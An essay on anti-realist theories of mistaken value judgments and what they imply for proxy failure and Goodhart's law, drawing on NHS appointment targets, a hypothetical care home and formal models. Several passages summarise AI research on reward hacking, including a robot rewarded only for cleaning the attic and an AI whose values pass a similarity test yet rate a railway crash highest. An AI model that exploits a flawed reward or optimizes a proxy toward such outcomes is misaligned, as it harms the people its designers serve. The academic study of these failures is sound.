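# Anti-realist accounts of mistaken value judgments, and what they imply for proxy failure

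## What it means for a proxy to fail, and why anti-realism raises a difficulty

A value judgment is a judgment that something is good, bad, right, wrong or worth wanting. People usually think these judgments can be mistaken. A woman may decide that she was wrong to admire a cruel teacher, or that her grandparents' generation was wrong about beating children, and she means more than that opinions have changed. Philosophers disagree about what such a mistake consists of. Realists about value hold that some things are valuable regardless of anyone's attitudes, so a person who values the wrong things has missed a fact. Anti-realists deny that such facts exist, so they need another account of what the person got wrong.

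A similar question comes up wherever people manage by numbers. Schools, hospitals, companies and AI developers often pursue a measurable quantity, a proxy, in place of the thing they value. Proxy failure occurs when raising the proxy makes things worse, or less good than they could have been, by the standard the proxy stood for. A standard here is whatever someone measures an outcome or a value judgment against when calling it bad or mistaken. Writers on proxy failure tend to mention the standard only in passing, as "what we really want" or "true value", before explaining how proxies fail, but an anti-realist needs to say more about what that standard is.

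### Goodhart's law

The way proxies fail is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The broader version now in general use is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a reference entry on open scholarship, credits this version to Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997 about examinations.

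Appointments with British family doctors (general practitioners, or GPs) are an everyday example. The National Health Service wanted patients to have good access to a doctor, so it set a target that every patient should be able to see a health professional within 24 hours and a GP within 48. From 2004 it paid practices for meeting the target. Kontopantelis, Roland and Reeves (2010) report in *Patient experience of access to primary care* that many practices then substantially cut the number of appointments that patients could book in advance. A practice that holds back appointments has more of them free at short notice, so its figures improve. But patients found it harder to see the doctor they preferred on the day they chose. The health department later began to reward advance booking as well. In a survey of nearly two million patients in 2007/8, 86 percent of those who tried to get an appointment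 within two days succeeded, compared with 76 percent of those who tried to book further ahead.

Some practices avoided the distortion. Meade and Brown (2006), in *Improving access for patients*, surveyed practice managers in the west of Northern Ireland and found that 53 of the 54 practices with bookable appointments still offered them more than two days ahead. They add that managers may have had reason to overstate their practices' flexibility.

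John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, proposed the term "proxy failure" for cases like this. They call the party with the goal the regulator, and the parties it rewards or selects the agents. On their account, pressure toward failure arises when rewards follow the proxy and agents can raise the proxy in ways partly independent of the goal, such as holding back appointments. The government could hardly have avoided using a proxy, since nobody can directly observe good access across the more than 8,000 practices in England, let alone pay practices for it.

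### The goal in the definition

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalize the idea in a way that makes its assumption of a true goal explicit. A system has a set of possible states *s*, and its regulator has a "true goal" G, which assigns each state a number G(*s*). The regulator does not know enough to act on G, so it uses a metric M, which also assigns each state a number, and admits only states where M(*s*) reaches some threshold *c*. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between the metric and "a goal which the optimizer intends" to collapse.

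They distinguish four ways this can happen. The simplest is regressional. If M equals G plus random noise, selecting states with a high M also selects states where the noise is high, so G will on average be lower than M suggests. In the extremal kind, a very high M puts the system in unfamiliar conditions where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. In the causal kind, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between M and G. In the adversarial kind, agents pursuing their own aims break it. The GP target is an example of the adversarial kind, because the payment gave practices a reason to raise M and they found a way to do so that the regulator had not considered.

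A collapse of this kind need not do any harm. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a regulator can sometimes raise the metric without affecting the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimizing general-purpose AI, distinguishes a weak regime, in which pursuing M further becomes useless, from a strong one, in which pursuing it further lowers the expected value of G. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth initially reserves "proxy failure" for cases where maximizing the proxy eventually lowers true utility. The wider definition used here also covers cases where things turn out less good than they could have been, because a home or a hospital that spends its effort on a useless number has failed at something even if nobody ends up worse off than before.

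Each definition requires G, because without it the proxy has nothing to diverge from. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI models exploit flaws in the rewards used to train them, describes G as a "true, unobserved objective" that captures what the developers want. In Neth's paper, G is a true utility function, which may represent moral, aesthetic, prudential or any other value. So G belongs to the regulator in one of these works, to the developers in the survey, and to an unspecified "we" in Neth's paper.

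### Realists and anti-realists

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains the dispute about objectivity with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon regardless of what anyone thinks, and if everybody believed otherwise, they would be wrong. It is also worth $1,000, but that depends on people, since it would be worth more if they all thought it was. Realists think that at least some facts about value are like the fact that the diamond is made of carbon. They can still think that value has something to do with minds. For example, a utilitarian who holds that happiness is the only good thing, and would be even if everyone despised it, is a realist, although happiness is a state of mind.

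There are several kinds of anti-realism. Subjectivists hold that things are valuable because someone has a favorable attitude toward them. In the simplest version of this view, a speaker who calls stealing wrong is reporting that she disapproves of it.

Response-dependence is related to that view but more elaborate. It holds that to be valuable is to draw a certain response from certain people under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives the general form for actions: an action has the moral property in question if and only if subject S would have response R to it in circumstances C. Being disgusting is a similar property, since it depends on how things strike people but not on how they strike any one person on any one day. The account's plausibility depends on the choice of S, R and C, and most choices are absurd. For example, the entry describes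 a version in which wrongness depends on what J. Edgar Hoover would snicker at first thing in the morning.

Expressivists think that value judgments express attitudes or plans and do not describe facts, even facts about attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* gives the example "Petal ought to avoid eating too much". A realist would take this as a description of Petal and what she ought to do. An emotivist, an early kind of expressivist, would take it as an expression of the speaker's disapproval of Petal's habits, and other writers in this tradition would take it as a preference or a command. The philosopher Simon Blackburn and others have developed quasi-realism, a program that aims to show that expressivists are entitled to speak of truth, error and objectivity in ethics as realists do.

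Error theorists, of whom John Mackie is the best known, agree with realists that value judgments are claims about objective facts. But they think that no such facts exist and that value judgments are therefore never true.

The borders between these positions are in dispute. Roderick Firth, who tied moral facts to the reactions of an imagined ideal observer, called his theory objectivist, though others file it with the anti-realists. The philosopher Crispin Wright remarked that someone who announces that she is a realist about ethics has, for most philosophical audiences, "accomplished little more than to clear her throat". For the purpose of understanding mistakes, the labels matter less than the exact form of the link between value and attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism sets out three forms, using an imaginary Mary:

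- *x* is good if and only if Mary approves of *x*.
- *x* is good if and only if Mary would approve of *x* in such-and-such circumstances.
- *x* is good if and only if *x* merits Mary's approval.

If goodness is what Mary approves of, she can hardly be wrong about it unless she misreads her own mind. If it is what she would approve of in better circumstances, her present approval can be mistaken, and how often depends on which circumstances we choose. Defining goodness as what merits approval leaves the most room for error, but "merits" is itself a value word, so explaining what makes approval merited raises the original question again.

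### Where the difficulty lies

An anti-realist seems at first to have no trouble with G. In Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, "true" distinguishes the goal from the metric, and G is simply what the regulator wants. Anti-realists do not deny that people want things. They can say that the health service wanted patients to have good access to doctors and got less of it than it paid for, without assuming that values exist independently of attitudes. Peahens choose mates by their plumage as if to secure healthy offspring, and John and colleagues call even this a "goal", without supposing that the peahen has it in mind.

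That answer covers the easy cases. But suppose the minister had cared only about the published figure. M and G would then have been the same, so by definition the proxy could not have failed, however long patients waited for the doctor who knew them. Most people would still say that the minister was aiming at the wrong thing, even if they thought he was sincere and understood what "good" means. Gert (2013), in *Response-Dependent Theories*, observes that if a sincere and competent speaker can make this sort of error, that seems to support the view that some evaluative properties are objective. A realist can say that the minister's goal fell short of what is valuable. An anti-realist has to find the standard somewhere among people's attitudes, and the minister's own attitudes can't supply it because he cares only about the figure.

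Basing the standard on the attitudes of the people affected carries a different risk. It may tie the standard so closely to what they say or do that the two cannot differ. John and colleagues discuss an example from economics, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's argument that an addict's drug-taking reflects the addict's preferences by definition, because preferences are what choices reveal. On that assumption, the addict's behavior cannot diverge from what the addict wants, and John and colleagues object that this rules out this kind of proxy failure in advance. They need to distinguish the preferences that show in behavior from the preferences that count, but they leave open what makes a preference count. There may be no single answer, since a person may have no single set of true values for G to represent.

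So an anti-realist's standard has to depend on attitudes and still be something that actual attitudes, including sincere and widely shared ones, can miss.

### Four ways for a satisfaction score to rise

The owners of a hypothetical care home want its residents to live well. Each month the home asks every resident to rate life there from 0 to 10, and the manager's bonus depends on the average. Over two years the average rises from 6 to 9. Perhaps the cooking has improved and the days have become more interesting, but four less encouraging explanations would also fit these figures.

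*Misreport.* The residents are as bored and lonely as before, and no more content. They write 9 because a member of staff sits beside them while they fill in the form, and they have learned that a low number leads to an awkward conversation.

*Concealment.* The residents are content only because the staff keep facts from them. The manager has canceled the physiotherapy that would have kept them walking, and he discourages their children from visiting. If the residents knew, they would be angry.

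In the reshaping case, the home has changed what the residents want. A daily sedative and a program that trains them to expect little have left them wanting only warmth, meals and television. They know about the sedative and the program and are no longer troubled by them, though they would have been appalled two years earlier.

*Informed contentment.* Nobody has deceived, drugged or trained the residents. They know what the home could offer, have tried the garden, the choir and the outings, and have thought the matter over. They settle on a thin life in front of the television. Their minds wouldn't be changed by more information, more reflection, wider experience or anything else they would count as an improvement. If they are still mistaken, they have made a fundamental error, which is a mistaken value that would survive every change its holder would count as an improvement.

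Misreport is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who alters grades, which changes M without improving learning. How to classify the other three depends on what G is. If the home's goal is that residents should be content, then in all three G has risen along with M, and the manager has earned his bonus. Anyone who thinks that concealment or reshaping is a failure must be judging by more than the residents' contentment.

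The fourth case, informed contentment, should count for less than the others when we test an account of value. Hardly anyone would defend the manager who hides the canceled physiotherapy, but many people would say that old people who know their own minds are entitled to stay in their armchairs, and that it is impertinent to call their lives a failure. An account of value is therefore not refuted just because it gives no grounds for condemning the fourth case. Realism by itself does not settle the cases either, because a realist who thinks that contentment is the only good will find nothing lacking in the residents' lives, whether or not they are sedated.

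### Mistaken judgments and disappointing outcomes

In the care home, a resident's value judgment can be mistaken, and the outcome can fall short of a standard. These two problems are easy to confuse.

In the case of misreport, the outcome falls short although no resident has made a mistake about value. The residents know that their days are dreary but write something else on the form. A resident can also misjudge the home when it has not failed her. She may think it a bad place because she falsely believes that the staff read her letters, and she would like it if she knew they didn't.

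The distinction matters because a theory may allow for one of these and not the other. An error theorist thinks that every judgment that something is good is untrue, so none of the residents' judgments can be mistaken in a way that the others are not. But the error theorist can still agree that the owners wanted lively residents and got sedated ones. A simple subjectivist who thinks that residents can hardly be wrong about what is good for them can also agree that they are not getting it. A theory of mistaken judgment therefore supplies a theory of proxy failure only if it also yields a standard for outcomes.

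### Three questions for each account

The anti-realist accounts of error differ in the standards they leave standing, and the care home gives a way of comparing them.

1. Which of the four cases can the account call a failure? Misreport is the least demanding, since it needs only a difference between what residents feel and what they write. Informed contentment is the most demanding, because the residents' own attitudes, however improved by their own lights, are all on the side of the score.

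2. By whose attitudes is it a failure? The candidates include the residents as they are, the residents as they once were or would be if they knew more, the owners, the families, and the outsider who is passing judgment. The choice can reverse the verdict. The reshaped residents approve of their lives and their earlier selves would not have. And if only an outsider's attitudes condemn the sedative, the manager may fairly ask why the outsider's attitudes should count for more than the residents'.

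3. Is the standard definite enough to rank outcomes? *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* counts a proxy reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks the possible outputs, and that definition has no application where there is no order to preserve. Neth argues from a formal model that the order can be fairly loose. Still, if the residents' attitudes pull in several directions, or if different ways of improving those attitudes lead to different preferences, there may be no answer to whether a safer home with fewer outings is better than a livelier one with more falls. A rise in the score that came with a move from one to the other would then be neither a success nor a failure.

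## How definite a standard must be for a proxy to fail it

A proxy can fail by a standard much looser than one that gives every possible care home a number. Such numbers would be definite enough for any purpose, but few anti-realists would promise them, because people feel strongly about some things and vaguely about others, and have never thought about most. How loose the standard can be is partly a mathematical question, and a model from AI research helps to answer it.

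### A model of proxy optimization

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a powerful machine an incomplete list of what she cares about. Neth applies their model to proxies in general and asks what it assumes about value.

A state of the world is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature that matters. In the care home, the features might be the residents' contentment, their mobility and the company they have. True utility, *u*, gives each state a number that depends on all *n* features, while the proxy's number depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*. The remaining features are "unmentioned".

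Every feature uses up resources, and a state is feasible only if its features together use no more than the resources available. Each feature also has a lower bound. Within these limits, the optimizer moves from state to state until it settles on one where the proxy is as high as possible. By then, every feature the proxy leaves out has fallen to its lower bound.

To see why, suppose the home has maximized its satisfaction score and still spends money on the residents' mobility, which the score does not count. It could spend slightly less on mobility without lowering the score, then raise the score by spending the savings on something it does count. So the score was not at its maximum. The same reasoning applies to any other feature the score does not count, as long as that feature is above its lower bound.

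This argument requires every feature to use up some resource. If good manners take no effort from the staff, the home gains nothing by dropping them. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee objects that assumptions of this type are "doing a lot of work". The argument also describes only where optimization ends, not how fast it gets there. The Northern Irish GP practices that kept offering advance appointments had evidently not reached that end point.

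More importantly for an anti-realist, the argument does not use *u*. It shows what happens to the unmentioned features, but not whether that is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". Calling it a failure requires a further premise about value.

### Happiness and beauty

Neth gives an example with two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True utility is their sum, *u* = *x* + *y*. Neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone.

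The best state splits the budget evenly, so 2^x and 2^y are both 10, *x* and *y* are both about 3.32, and *u* is about 6.64. Maximizing the proxy instead reduces beauty to 0. That still uses 1 of the 20, since 2^0 is 1, and the remaining 19 allows about 4.25 units of happiness, so *u* is also about 4.25.

Whether the proxy has made things worse depends on the starting point. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), where *u* is 6, and the optimizer reduces beauty only when it has to. At first the budget has some slack, so happiness can rise to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, and *u* rises with it. After that, more happiness means less beauty. By the time happiness reaches 4, beauty is down to 2 and *u* is back at 6. Gaining the last quarter-unit of happiness eliminates the two remaining units of beauty.

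A world that starts at (2, 2), where *u* is 4, ends in the same corner. This leaves it slightly better off, but it misses most of the improvement it could have had.

### Three premises about value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a premise that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any number *r*, the set of states that fit the budget (ignoring the lower bounds) and have a true utility of at least *r* is closed and bounded. Roughly, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction without eventually breaking the budget or pushing true utility below *r*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if Compactness holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility down to any chosen level, provided that a feature the proxy omits has a low enough lower bound.

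Neth finds this premise too weak because of the proviso about lower bounds. The happiness and beauty example satisfies Compactness, yet optimizing the proxy still improves a world that starts at (2, 2), because beauty cannot fall below 0, which limits the loss.

Compactness is also too strong, since it excludes every utility function that has a floor, meaning a limit on how bad things can get. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with a function that squeezes the same sums into the range between 0 and 1 and preserves their order. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and the proxy still leads to the corner. But every state now has a utility above 0, so the set of feasible states with a utility of at least 0 includes all the feasible states. That set extends downward without limit, so it is not compact.

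Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Maximizing the proxy pushes all the unmentioned features to their lower bounds, so if Minimal Balance holds, maximizing the proxy never leads to a best state. Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the features to parties bargaining over a fixed budget. A good bargain would not leave all the parties representing unmentioned features with the bare minimum.

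Actual Balance requires that some feature the proxy doesn't mention is above its lower bound in the status quo, and that the status quo is better than every feasible state in which that feature is at its lower bound. This holds at (3, 3), where *u* is 6, because *u* is at most 4.25 in every feasible state without beauty. It does not hold at (2, 2). When Actual Balance is true, maximizing the proxy makes things worse than they were. When only Minimal Balance is true, maximizing the proxy may just leave things worse than they could have been, which also counts as proxy failure on the definition used here.

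Both premises are claims about what is valuable, and they can be false. In the case of informed contentment, the residents may give no weight to outings, the choir or the garden. The best affordable home by their own ranking then spends nothing on these. If they are the only things the satisfaction score leaves out, Minimal Balance is false by the residents' standard, and the proxy has not failed them.

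### What the numbers have to mean

The function *u* gives every state an exact number, which seems like a lot for attitudes to supply. Neth tests how much of this detail matters by changing the numbers according to a rule, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If a premise stays true under the new numbers, it did not depend on what the rule changed.

Compactness stays true if we multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant. Decision theorists call this a positive affine change and normally treat the result as the same utility function, because it preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between states. But Compactness can fail under other changes that keep the states in order, as the squeezed function shows. Actual Balance stays true under any change that preserves the order, because it depends only on which of two states is better. Minimal Balance stays true under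 any change that keeps the best states best, even if the order of the others changes.

Neth describes this as a question of how much "realism about utility" each premise needs. Realism about utility is different from realism about value. A realist about value may think that happiness and beauty are both objectively good, but that no fact settles how much of one is worth how much of the other. A subjectivist may have a complete ranking of every holiday she could take.

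The mathematics therefore requires a ranking of states, or at least some best states, and works the same way whatever makes that ranking correct, such as objective facts, the residents' wishes or the plans of someone judging the home. An anti-realist account is definite enough if it supplies such a ranking or set of best states. Coherence alone is not enough, since, as Neth points out, an agent can be perfectly coherent in pursuing terrible aims.

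### Gaps in the ranking

One of the NeurIPS referees doubted that a single real number for each state could capture human preferences in general, and expected partial orders instead, which rank some pairs of states and leave others unranked. Neth's results partly answer this objection, because the order that Actual Balance needs can be incomplete.

This is because the premise only requires comparing the starting state with each feasible state in which the neglected feature has reached its lower bound. Suppose the residents cannot rank the safer home against the livelier one, but they prefer their present home to every affordable home in which nobody ever visits. If the satisfaction score ignores visits, maximizing it will still leave them worse off.

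Some partial orders, however, leave too many pairs of states unranked to show that the proxy failed. The most cautious order ranks one state above another only if the first has at least as much of every feature and more of at least one. By that order, the proxy's corner at (4.25, 0) is not worse than (3, 3) or (3.32, 3.32), because it has more happiness, so nobody could criticize the proxy for ending up there. An account of value can rank the corner lower only if it implies that the extra happiness does not make up for the loss of all the beauty. It need not fix an exchange rate between happiness and beauty for every case, but it must settle some trade-offs, especially extreme ones. If an account yields several rival rankings and relies only on the verdicts they share, the rankings must agree on those trade-offs.

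In *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, a response to John and colleagues, Fernández-Dols (2024) argues that we should not classify proxies as failures or successes at all, because most of them are impossible translations of abstract goals, which have many meanings, into concrete measures that supposedly have one. He thinks that whether people regard a proxy as successful depends on how willing a social system is to maintain the illusion that the goal has been achieved.

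He is right that a goal like "living well" has many meanings, and that this leaves many comparisons unsettled, though not all of them. In the case of misreport, the residents are bored, lonely and afraid to fill in a form honestly, so they are not living well in almost every sense of the phrase. Even when an abstract goal is too vague for us to rank two decent homes against each other, we can still use it to rank both above that one.

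### When an order is not enough

Some questions require more than a ranking of states. Neth defines two measures of the loss from using a proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state where the proxy is highest. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state where the proxy is highest. In the example, the ideal loss is about 2.4. The actual loss is about 1.75 if the world starts at (3, 3) and about −0.25, a small gain, if it starts at (2, 2).

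We can use these measures to decide whether to discover and pursue true utility when doing so itself reduces utility. It is worthwhile as long as the reduction is no greater than the ideal loss. But the measures require *u* to be unique up to positive affine transformations. The table below compares *u* with another function, *v* = 2^u, which ranks all the states in the same order.

| State | *u* | *v* = 2^u |
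|---|---|---|
| (3.32, 3.32), the best state | 6.64 | 100 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 64 |
| (2.75, 2.75) | 5.5 | 45.3 |
| (4.25, 0), where the proxy leads | 4.25 | 19 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 16 |

For a world that starts at (3, 3), the actual loss is about 73 percent of the ideal loss if we use *u* and about 56 percent if we use *v*. An account that only ranks worlds gives no reason to prefer either figure. The owners of the care home could use it to learn that things have gotten worse, but not whether they have gotten bad enough to justify an expensive study of what the residents want.

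Uncertainty creates the same need. A gamble with an even chance of the best state and the proxy's corner has an expected *u* of about 5.45, slightly less than the 5.5 of having (2.75, 2.75) for certain. Its expected *v* is 59.5, well above the certain state's 45.3. The two functions therefore rank the gamble and the certain state differently, even though they rank every pair of states the same way. To choose between the functions, an account would have to draw on people's attitudes to risk as well as to outcomes.

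AI researchers often define failure in terms of an order, then use expected values to apply the definition. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies, or ways of behaving, in opposite orders. Suppose a robot should clean three equally important rooms but gets a reward only for the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the true reward ranks cleaning the two rooms higher. The definition mentions only the order of the policies, but Skalse and colleagues order them by expected reward. Once policies can involve chance, that order depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

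Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a status quo baseline, as Actual Balance does. They say reward hacking occurs when optimizing a proxy leads to a lower true reward than some existing "base policy" achieves. To exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the exact reverse of the true reward, they also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. This correlation depends on the sizes of differences in reward.

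Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also start from the status quo. Their true reward represents the preferences of an AI's designer on a scale from −1 to 1. They set the threshold for catastrophe at or below the "contemporary value", which they think of as the value of the designer's position before deploying any AI. For an electricity company, this would be the value of running the grid as its staff run it now.

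Baselines like these suit an account that builds the standard out of people's attitudes, because people usually have firmer views about whether they would give up what they have than about what the best possible world would be like.

### The fragility of value

Recent work on whether human value is "fragile" seems to assume a more definite standard than Actual Balance does. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine researchers who train an AI until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimize the world. The researchers want to know whether an AI with disastrous values could pass. Cross and colleagues represent human value as a function that gives every state a real number. They call the AI's value function catastrophic if optimizing it ever more powerfully, by any method, drives expected human value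 down to its lowest possible level. They also define a partial version, in which expected human value ends up at or below a chosen level, η.

In the simplest setting, there are finitely many states, and humans and the AI value each on a shared scale from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. The test limits how many states the AI may value differently from humans. If humans regard no state as perfect, a test that allows even one difference will pass some catastrophic value function. Suppose an AI controls two switches at a railroad junction. Humans value three of the four settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.

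When states vary continuously, a proxy passes the test if it rarely differs from human value by more than a set tolerance. However strict this test is, some catastrophic function passes it. Such a function follows human value closely almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the state humans value least.

Both results use a common numerical scale, mainly to define how similar the AI's values are to ours. An account that supplies only a ranking of states is enough to describe the disaster, in which the AI's favorite state is the one that humans rank last. But a ranking is not enough to define what it means for the AI's values to be within 1 percent of ours.

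In a third setting, Cross and colleagues remove the central flaw in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model by giving the AI an objective that includes every feature humans care about, though it may trade them off differently. The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible states in which no feature can increase unless another decreases. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the range of feasible states is bounded, such an AI can bring human value down to η or below exactly when some state on the frontier is that bad by human standards.

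In the happiness and beauty example, the corner at (4.25, 0) lies on the frontier. Maximizing 20*x* + *y*, a proxy that counts both features but gives happiness twenty times the weight of beauty, leads to that corner, just as maximizing *x* alone does. Here too the standard only has to rank states, since η could be the value of any state we choose for comparison. The result shows only that such proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues stress that they have not estimated how likely training is to produce one.

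Even so, it raises a difficulty for any account that takes only a list of what people care about from their attitudes. If the list included contentment, mobility and company, as it might, a home that sacrificed all mobility and company for contentment could still be on the frontier, alongside a home that provided a fair amount of all three. The list alone gives no reason to prefer the second home, so that reason has to come from something else in people's attitudes.

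## Views that leave almost no room for error: simple subjectivism, emotivism and error theory

Simple subjectivism is the most direct way to build a standard out of people's attitudes. It holds that "X is good" means "I approve of X", where "I" is the speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no professional philosopher endorses a view this crude. But subtler accounts have to avoid its main fault, and owners who assume that whatever their residents like is good for them rely on something close to it.

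### Why a sincere judgment is almost always true

Suppose a resident named Edith says, "This is a good home." According to simple subjectivism, her sentence is true if she approves of the home and false if she doesn't. So if she is sincere, she can be wrong only by misreading her own attitude. How the home treats her and what it hides from her make no difference as long as she still approves of it.

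*Simple Ethical Subjectivism*, a teaching page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, presents an objection to simple subjectivism. If a moral judgment amounts to approval or disapproval, and we are infallible about what we approve of, then we are infallible about morality. The page concludes that the theory is false, since we plainly are not infallible about morality.

The premise that we are infallible about our own approval is too strong. Edith may have written 9 on the form so often that she believes she likes the home, although she dreads every morning there. On this view, her judgment that it is a good home is then false. But the objection still holds, because few of the mistakes people find in their own values are like Edith's. The woman who regrets admiring a cruel teacher really did admire him. If "he is a good teacher" meant only that she approved of him, it was true when she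 said it, and "he is a bad teacher" is true now, so she has changed her mind without correcting a mistake. David Hume's remark that all sentiment is right would, taken alone, have the same result.

Suikkanen points out in *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism* that this view of what moral words mean also entails that an act is right if and only if the speaker approves of it. If Edith's daughter came to approve of sedating the residents, "sedating them is right" would become true when she said it, even though the sedatives' effects had not changed.

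### What the residents' approval can settle

A simple subjectivist can call misreporting a failure of measurement. The owners use the form to find out whether residents approve of their lives, and the residents who misreport don't approve of theirs.

Concealment is harder for simple subjectivism to handle. If Edith doesn't know about the canceled physiotherapy and approves of the home, then "this is a good home" is true when she says it, even though her approval rests on a false belief. A subjectivist could reply that Edith also disapproves, in general, of homes that let people lose the use of their legs, so her home is bad by an attitude she already has. That is a fair reply if she has the general attitude, but that attitude conflicts with her approval of this particular home, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one to the other. If she has never thought about physiotherapy, she may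 not have the general attitude at all. We can say that she would be angry if she knew, but simple subjectivism counts only the attitudes she actually has.

In the reshaping case, the residents approve of the sedated life now but would have condemned it two years ago. Each judgment is true at its own time. Things have gotten worse by the old attitudes and better by the new ones, and simple subjectivism gives us no basis for choosing between them. In the case of informed contentment, nothing in the residents' attitudes counts against the home.

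If Edith's daughter disapproves of the home, she speaks truly when she says "this home has failed my mother", even in the case of informed contentment. So an outsider can truly condemn the home in all four cases. But disapproval is all that makes the condemnation true, and the manager who approves of his own work also speaks truly when he calls it a success.

### One outcome, two verdicts

The difference between these verdicts also affects whether Actual Balance holds. This is Neth's premise that the status quo is better than any feasible state without some feature the proxy ignores. Suppose the satisfaction score ignores outings. The daughter ranks the home as it was two years ago above every affordable home without outings. Edith, whom the home has since trained to expect little, ranks the warm, quiet home that resulted above the old one. For outings, the premise is therefore true by the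 daughter's ranking and false by Edith's. The same rise in the score is then a proxy failure for the daughter and a success for Edith, although neither has made a mistake in logic or about the facts.

The philosopher G. E. Moore objected that this theory would make the same action both right and wrong, and one could similarly object that the home would have to be both good and bad. *Ethical Subjectivism*, an encyclopedia entry, replies that "right" on this theory means "approved of by me, the speaker". One person can truly call an action right while another truly calls it wrong, but nobody can truly call it both. The daughter can accept that the manager approves of the home and still call it bad.

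A more serious worry is that the daughter and the manager no longer seem to disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* traces this objection to a book Moore published in 1912. If one person reports approval and another reports disapproval, both reports can be true, so they do not conflict. An owner deciding whether to pay the manager's bonus would learn from the two of them only that one is pleased and the other is not.

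### Ayer's emotivism

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer also rejected simple subjectivism. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he observed that a man who admits he sometimes approves of what is bad does not contradict himself, but he would if "bad" meant "disapproved of by me".

Ayer believed that a statement that isn't true by definition means something only if observation could count for or against it. No observation could test whether stealing is wrong, so he concluded that "stealing is wrong" states nothing. On his view, someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it, and expresses disapproval with something like a tone of horror. "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to "Stealing money!!", with the exclamation marks showing the disapproval. Ayer distinguished expressing disapproval from reporting it. A man who yawns, for example, can express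 boredom without asserting that he is bored.

This view, emotivism, avoids the infallibility objection because it denies that value judgments can be correct, so no feeling can make them correct. It also implies that they cannot be mistaken. If the manager calls the home a triumph and the daughter calls it a disgrace, neither is right or wrong, just as a groan is neither true nor false.

Ayer admitted that if Moore's argument about disagreement refuted simple subjectivism, it would refute emotivism too. He answered that people never really dispute about value. When we try to change someone's mind about an action, we argue that he has misjudged the motive, the effects or the circumstances. We hope he will share our attitude once he accepts the facts, and he usually does if he had an upbringing similar to ours. If he accepts all the facts and still disagrees, we give up and say his moral sense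 is distorted. Ayer thought this was mere abuse, since we have no argument to show that our values are superior.

This describes the quarrel over concealment quite well. The daughter and the manager can argue about whether physiotherapy would have kept Edith walking and whether she would mind having lost the ability to walk. But in the case of informed contentment they may agree on both questions, and on Ayer's view they would then have nothing left to argue about.

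Ayer challenged doubters to invent a moral argument that didn't come down to a question of fact or logic. That is difficult, partly because he counted appeals to shared principles as logic. But people can also doubt their values when they aren't arguing with anyone. The daughter might know everything about her mother's contented life and still wonder whether she is wrong to look down on it. On Ayer's view, she could only discover a factual mistake or an inconsistency, and she is looking for neither.

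Her thought also raises a problem about language. She can say "I may be wrong that this life is bad" without expressing disapproval of the life, so "This life!!" can't replace "this life is bad" within that sentence. Later expressivists have tried to explain both her doubt and the sentence she uses to express it.

### Mackie's error theory

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher John Mackie argued that people who make value judgments ordinarily assume that values are part of the fabric of the world and prescribe how we should act. He also argued that no such values exist.

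Dines (2023), in *Ethics Without Errors*, uses an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce to show how arguments for error theories work. Some Polynesian cultures have the concept of *tapu*, a forbidden uncleanness that spreads by contact and that people can remove by ritual washing. An error theorist about *tapu* argues first that nothing counts as *tapu* without these features, and then that nothing has them. It follows that every claim that something is *tapu* is false. Moral error theorists similarly argue that nothing counts as wrong unless it gives people a reason to avoid it regardless of what they want, and that nothing gives such a reason.

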